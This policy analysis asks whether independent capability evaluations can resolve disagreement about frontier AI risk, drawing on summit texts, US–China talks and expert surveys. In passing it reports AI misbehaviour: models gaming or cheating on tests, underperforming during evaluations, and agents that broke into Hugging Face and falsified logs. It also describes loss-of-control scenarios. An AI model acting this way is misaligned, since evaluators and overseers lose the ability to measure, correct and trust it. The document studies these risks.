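# Scientific disagreement about the risks of future frontier AI models, and what capability evaluations can do to resolve it

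## Background to the disagreement and the proposal to test models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without help. Many governments accept that such models could threaten national security, by helping someone mount a large cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or by escaping human control. Scientists disagree about how great the danger is, and models that nobody has built yet are the hardest to judge. One proposal for narrowing the dispute is to have organizations that do not build the models test every new generation.

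The proposal grew out of an argument over whether AI needs an international agency. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that material from civil nuclear sites does not end up in weapons programmes. OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" in May 2023, and critics objected within weeks. Haydn Belfield (2024), a Cambridge researcher, answered the critics in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He wrote the paper on a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He dated it September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025.

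### The critics and Belfield's reply

Belfield sorts the criticism into three objections: states do not agree on the danger, software is too intangible to inspect, and the IAEA itself has failed. He replies that training a frontier model takes huge and visible quantities of chips and electricity, which inspectors could monitor, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The objection about agreement is harder to answer, and his response to it involves testing models.

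Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued from nuclear history that states act together against a global threat only after they agree that it is credible and agree on what it is. Stewart added that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, similarly argued that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what they do, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" for a catastrophic risk from AI. Foreign Policy's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) instead expressed doubt that states could build an agency like the IAEA for AI fast enough, and Watson, in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, attacked the IAEA's record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance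 Research* (2025), a literature review, still lists the lack of agreement about the threat among the common critiques.

Belfield's reply makes three separate claims. The first is that the key states already agree that frontier AI could pose significant national security challenges. The second is that scientists disagree about how significant these challenges are, because they understand the risks of current models fairly well but those of future models less well. The third is that independent evaluations will provide the evidence to settle this disagreement by showing how much a given model adds to, for example, the biological or cyber abilities of malicious actors.

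The critics wanted agreement on the scale and nature of the danger, but Belfield says only that states agree there could be one. A government can sign a summit declaration to that effect and still think the chance is tiny. The scientific dispute matters to the politics because agreement on the scale of the danger is still missing.

The claim about tests also has a gap, because an evaluation gives evidence about the model tested, while the uncertainty Belfield describes is about models that do not exist yet. He proposes waiting for AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to evaluate the GPT-5 generation over 2025. The models that were "coming" in September 2024 would then be current and have test results. This works for only one generation at a time, and by the time the results are in, scientists are already arguing about the next. To assess models before they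 exist, someone has to reason from those the institutes have tested to those they have not.

Belfield's remark that scientists understand the current generation fairly well referred to the models of 2024 and is harder to defend now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The report is the second edition of a survey of the science that governments initiated at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and over 100 experts contributed to it. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that one OpenAI model cheated so much on tests that METR could not reliably measure its capabilities (Uppsala University, 2026).

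The nuclear half of the comparison is weaker than the critics assume. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the agency's founders as the future of AI does to policymakers today, and several of them thought the spread of weapons could not be stopped. States took more than a decade after the war to set up the agency, and their agreement did not bring early results. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023) quotes an official history that describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years. Belfield himself notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

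If Röhrlich is right, an agency can start work before its members agree on the danger. That would make both the critics' premise and the case for testing as a precondition much weaker. On Röhrlich's account, states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Evaluations might therefore be politically useful well before they settle any scientific question.

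Some who rejected the nuclear model proposed an expert panel to address scientific disagreement. Afina and Lewis wanted a body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) outlined a Commission on Frontier AI that would convene experts to assess questions such as dangerous dual-use capabilities. A testing body would produce new evidence for such a panel to weigh. Belfield wants both, and expects the AI summits and the reports led by Yoshua Bengio to contribute alongside the evaluations.

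Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need something like an IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In September Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The two countries asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are ability levels set in advance to trigger action. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore among the endorsers. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States,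 China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*.

### Why a new generation can surprise its makers

Belfield defines frontier models largely by size, as models that are trained with more computing power than any before them and may pose significant risks to national security. When he wrote, regulators were converging on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 three years earlier. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier models by danger rather than size, as highly capable models whose abilities could be enough to severely threaten public safety, for example by designing chemical weapons or evading human control.

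As Belfield says, size is a stand-in for ability. Regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but developers and governments often discover those abilities only after training, or even after release.

A model's skills come from training, and developers do not program them one by one. Training starts with a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called "weights". Developers run enormous quantities of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the next word badly. Some grasp of chemistry helps to predict the next word of a chemistry paper, and the same goes for computer code, so the network develops abilities that the training objective does not specify. The trained network has billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular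 output, let alone read a list of skills off the weights. They therefore have to test the model on tasks to find out what it can do. After the main training run, developers add further ability by refining the model for particular uses and letting it use more computing power on each answer.

None of this contradicts Belfield's working assumption that performance keeps rising reliably with more computing power and data. A developer can be confident that its next model will be better overall without knowing which skills it will gain. In a recent case, the magazine UN Today reported that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and that the model gained this skill as its reasoning improved. Anthropic held the model back from public release and gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions.

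### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is something a model can do, or can help a person do. A propensity is what the model tends to do in practice. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

Take a model that can write working code to break into a hospital's network. That is a capability. Whether it writes the code when a stranger asks, or breaks in unasked while doing some other job, is a question of propensity. The risk depends on both and on a good deal outside the model: how many people would try, whether existing tools already let them, how well the hospital defends itself, and what happens to patients if the defence fails. In its simplest form the estimate is a product:

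expected harm = probability of the event × size of the harm if it happens

A capability test bears on part of the probability and, sometimes, on the size. The rest has to come from elsewhere.

Capability and propensity can also change independently. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so the scores alone would not have revealed the change. METR had the opposite problem with the OpenAI model, whose propensity to cheat made the measurement of its capability unreliable.

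The distinction also explains how scientists can accept the same test result and still disagree. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought the harm severe enough to deserve attention. The last position depends more on the severity of the harm than on its probability, and a capability score alone would not refute it.

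### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions while this argument goes on. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. If governments act before the evidence is in, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and may then be stuck with them. If they wait for firm evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent the harm, for instance after a sudden leap in capability.

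After the report's first edition was written, but before it was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio, as chair, added a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

Evaluations ease the dilemma by providing some of the evidence earlier, ideally before release. They do not remove it, because test results can be inconclusive. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers released the models with additional safeguards, although they had no proof of the danger.

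That default is disputed. Some of the schemes that the 2025 edition describes call for safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. If a test is inconclusive, the developer goes ahead under the first kind of scheme but waits under the second. The outcome therefore depends largely on who has to produce the evidence, even when everyone interprets the test the same way.

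### From a test to a shared belief

Evaluations can do what Belfield hopes only if several steps succeed. Evaluators must test a model and obtain a score. Someone must then convert the score into an estimate of risk, and use that estimate to forecast the risk from the next generation of models. Finally, people and states that had no part in the test must believe the result.

The first step in this chain is already weak. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear materials give off unique signatures and that inspectors can detect the tiniest traces. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI capabilities have no equivalent, and that an evaluation can show that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. A high score is therefore firmer evidence than a low one, so a sceptic who sees a model succeed at a dangerous task has more reason to change their mind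 than a worried scientist who sees it fail.

Inferring risk from a test score is difficult because results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Test scores often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, but they can also understate what it can do, since experiments have found models performing below their ability during evaluations.

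The forecast for the next generation of models depends on current trends continuing, and developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

Whether test results lead to shared belief depends on who sees them. Belfield expected the institutes to share their results at least confidentially with partners, and probably with the public, perhaps with some details removed. The network he had in mind included institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and eight other countries. China was not a member, so on the most sensitive questions its government might have to accept a redacted finding from a rival's institute about a model that its own scientists had never examined.

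## What governments agree on about national security risks

Belfield's claim that the key states already agree is easier to test if agreement is divided into four levels: existence, severity (which includes timing), evidence and action. Two governments can both accept that AI might help someone build a biological weapon but disagree about how much harm would follow, or whether it could happen next year or only in twenty years. Even if they agree about that, they may disagree about what test result would show that the danger had arrived, and what to do then. Belfield claims agreement only on existence, whereas his critics wanted it on severity too.

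According to Belfield, frontier AI regulation was government policy in the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and he thought fear of cyber-weapons and biological weapons had driven it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American measure on Belfield's list, Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

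### The summit declarations

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), the United States, the United Kingdom, China and 25 other countries signed its declaration. The EU also signed. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control. They said developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure dangerous capabilities. The signatories themselves promised little beyond further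 talks and research.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) described the summit's declaration as recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". That is a fair description of the agreement that the risks exist, but only partly fair on their severity, because the signatories accepted that the harm could be catastrophic and gave no view on how likely it was.

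At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closest to agreeing on evidence. The Seoul Ministerial Statement describes severe risk in terms of what a model can do. Its examples include a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers committed to identifying thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit. The signatories included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China, which took part in the summit.

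Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made parallel promises in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. These promises were more precise than anything the governments had accepted, but they let each company decide what counted as intolerable.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no common thresholds. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement that was mostly about wider access to AI, jobs and sustainability. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill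 a transformative industry. Their shared refusal therefore does not show that the two governments agree about AI risk.

In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. It covered skills, access and trustworthy AI through voluntary initiatives. The most recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which six countries and ten companies signed. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

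| Text | United States | China | What the signatories took on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | More talks and research; encouraging developers to test |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Identifying thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | General principles on access, trust and sustainability |
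| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary initiatives |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Asking companies for mandatory testing; exploring a new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate"; incident alerts |

The United States and China have both signed only two of these texts, and neither text requires much of them. Of the two, only the Bletchley Declaration deals directly with catastrophic harm, and it is three years old. The summits have not produced a global framework for managing AI risks. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop one within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

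### What each government says on its own

Summit texts are compromises, and a government can sign a vague one without committing itself to anything. The documents it publishes for its own officials and companies probably show its beliefs more accurately.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, warns that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and assigns CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for such risks. The plan does not list loss of control among them, but it supports research into understanding and controlling AI systems, largely because the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

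The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute still studies whether models could escape human control and funds research on how to prevent it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply. Developers who follow it must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.

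China's main statement is its AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could find and exploit software flaws automatically. China was also more explicit than the United States about loss of control. The framework said nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an article from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. An expanded version released in September 2025 added that this might start with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website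 then linked the framework's new principle of "preventing loss of control" to threats to human survival.

Chinese policy also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, so a foreign reader could easily read too much into the term. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. These rules would cover an agent that deletes the wrong database, which is far less extreme than a machine that competes with humanity for power. Still, placing requirements on Chinese companies is better evidence of real concern than signing a summit statement, and CNA reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard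 for agent safety.

All four governments have described the dangers of cyber and biological misuse in writing. The EU, China and the United Kingdom have done the same for loss of control, but the United States has been much vaguer about it. None of these documents contains a probability. The closest any of them comes to a date is the American phrase "in the near future", which is qualified by "may".

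The documents also do not show how priorities differ. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on six main AI risks. According to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on Newsweek, he put regime security first because hostile forces could use foreign models to spread messages that threaten "political security". The other five were attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign intelligence services extracting sensitive data, restrictions on technology exports, challenges to social control, and AI in warfare. Biological weapons and rogue AI do not appear in that summary of his list, though an official with these priorities could still endorse the whole 2024 framework.

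### The reaction to the warnings of September 2026

Governments had to show their views more openly after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown in frontier AI. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX later endorsed it. Two days after the essay appeared, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

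Guo was answering a question about an essay that was partly about China, so this isn't necessarily a denial that the danger is real. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world, and had urged the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He had also written that slowing down globally would require China's cooperation. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty by asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's access to computing power.

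State media gave much the same reasons at greater length. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that its real aim was to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers. China Daily said the three American executives were engaged in a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and added that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". The Global Times also argued, as quoted by CNA, that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", which assumes that loss of control is a real risk.

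Other Chinese officials voiced specific fears in the same two weeks. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Chen wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

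None of this means Beijing supports slowing AI development. Since early 2026 it has been pushing every industry to adopt AI, and its policymakers mostly treat the technology as powerful but governable. But they accepted a delay in 2023, when Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules.

President Trump also rejected the call for a slowdown. He described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, WYSO reports. Chinese state media objected for the opposite reason: they saw the slowdown as a scheme to keep China behind. Neither objection depends on how dangerous the models are, so test results would not resolve either of them.

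### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the agreement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

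The two governments formalized that dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Both published lists of outcomes, and on AI the two lists match almost word for word. In the American version, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two commitments. Neither list contains anything about which risks the two sides have in mind or how serious they are.

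The lists differ over the name of the technology. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that when reporters asked about this, the foreign ministry replied that China "respects the US side's wording". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious about any agreement that only one side has announced.

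The leaders' remarks differed more than their texts. Xi said that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also put the American lead at a year or more and said that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

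Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The two sides announced no major breakthrough.

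The Americans described more than that. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", without giving details, and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) in The Epoch Times. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks included this.

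The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. This difference matters in practice because the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. The Lima agreement of 2024 was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

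Both governments believe that AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous, but each treats the other's models as the main problem, which gives it a reason to build faster. Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Chen's article raises the same concern about American models.

### Agreement on evidence and action

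The incident channel will force the two governments to discuss evidence, if only on a small scale. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He suggests that an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds are quite different. Triolo's would already have been met in 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

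Agreeing on what a test result shows about harm that has not happened yet is harder than agreeing about a past incident, and the two governments have only a plan to talk about testing. On 10 November Bessent said that he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be progress, since two countries that test in similar ways can at least compare scores. But it would not commit either country to sharing its results, and Trump's remarks about not opening up suggest that he would resist doing so.

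The key states therefore broadly agree only that the risks exist, and even there the American position on loss of control is weak. They disagree about how severe the risks are. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", while EU law requires developers to plan for catastrophe. The Seoul ministers' thresholds remain the most ambitious attempt to agree on evidence, but China never signed up to them, and the Paris summit ended without a common set.

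The United States and China have agreed in writing on a few things: a dialogue, a planned incident channel and the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to slow AI development, require testing or create an international agency. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on.

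The incident channel is a modest counterexample to Stewart's argument that states must agree on a threat before they act together. A government can want a hotline without any view on whether an accident is likely, because a hotline is easy to set up and obviously useful if one occurs. Measures that require a larger sacrifice, such as holding back a model that a rival might release anyway, would need agreement on how severe the threat is, and Belfield hopes that evaluations will help states reach it.

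How much capability evaluations could help depends on why governments differ. Brian Tse, whose organisation Concordia AI works on AI safety in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". If he is right, a new test score may change little in Beijing or Washington, because it doesn't settle whether a government should worry more about a rogue model than about hostile propaganda or losing the AI race.

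## How far experts disagree and over what

Tse's remark that experts largely agree is more accurate about which risks AI poses than about how large those risks are. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 50%. Tse co-authored one of the more detailed recent attempts to collect such estimates.

### What the surveys found

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert assessed the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

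The experts gave a mean probability of catastrophe of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards. Both figures fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The two categories overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend).

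"Catastrophe" here included more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert could therefore reach 21% by thinking mainly of a ruinous cyberattack that kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They concede that the harms at the different thresholds may not be equally severe.

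The experts' central expectations clustered around "substantial" harm, which on this scale means fewer than 100 casualties or up to $100 million in losses. They differed sharply over how much probability to give the catastrophic level, especially for risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which, unlike cybercrime, have no historical record to anchor an estimate. Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this interval is for the average estimate and can be narrow even when individual experts are far apart. The experts still disagreed about the extremes after two chances to read their colleagues' reasons and revise their estimates.

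The sample has limits too. Saeri and colleagues recruited through invitations, referrals and a public sign-up form, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. Nobody rated every risk, so each average is based on ratings from between 34 and 163 experts. Of the panel, 79% came from Europe or North America. The panellists were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

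An older survey of AI researchers in general had a similar split. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question. At least half of them answered 5% or less, while a minority gave much higher figures that raised the mean. They answered before most of the models in the current debate existed, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think today.

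The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites two more estimates, which are much further apart.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
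| Study with 89 superforecasters and other experts | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| The same study | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |

Each row describes a different outcome, so some of the spread comes from differences between the questions. But the nine forecasters gave a figure about 15 times as high as the superforecasters' 2.1%, and for a worse outcome. Their forecast covered an extra century, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a book about prediction, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. But her main conclusion is that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

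Some of these estimates also shift easily. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human survival and Kestin put counterarguments to him. The audience's mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. The levels mean little, because the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and one of the researchers was the speaker. The shift is more informative, because it happened without anyone at the event presenting a new measurement of any model.

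The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues did not resolve the split over loss of control that their first edition recorded. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, it describes early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It also calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Ambiguity about the risk's nature matters because experts who have different events in mind will not mean the same thing by a 10% chance.

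Clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that experts still differ substantially when they share definitions and information. Even colleagues with much the same background and evidence often end up far apart. The report traces the differences to three questions: whether current methods can keep producing more capable systems, how fast society will adopt the technology, and how suddenly capabilities will grow. It advises funders to find out whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values, since each calls for a different response.

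### Sorting the reasons

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the effects of AI in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The guests on this long-form interview show include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Language models summarized what each guest had said and broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models worked separately at each step, and a third compared their output and made the final decision.

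The models labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. On existential risk, they compared nearly every possible pairing of 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, 9,182 pairs in all. They classified 82% of the pairs as conclusions that one person could not hold together. They then looked for the premises on which the two arguments conflicted and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

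Guests state far more facts than forecasts, so raw counts of disagreements would be misleading. Koçak and colleagues therefore calculated how often each kind of disagreement would occur if disagreements were proportional to the number of premises of each kind. For instance, if 40% of the premises in two arguments are facts, about 40% of the disagreements between them would be about facts.

| Kind of premise | What it states | Expected share | Share of root disagreements |
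|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | What leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | What a term means | about 5.5% | about 4% |

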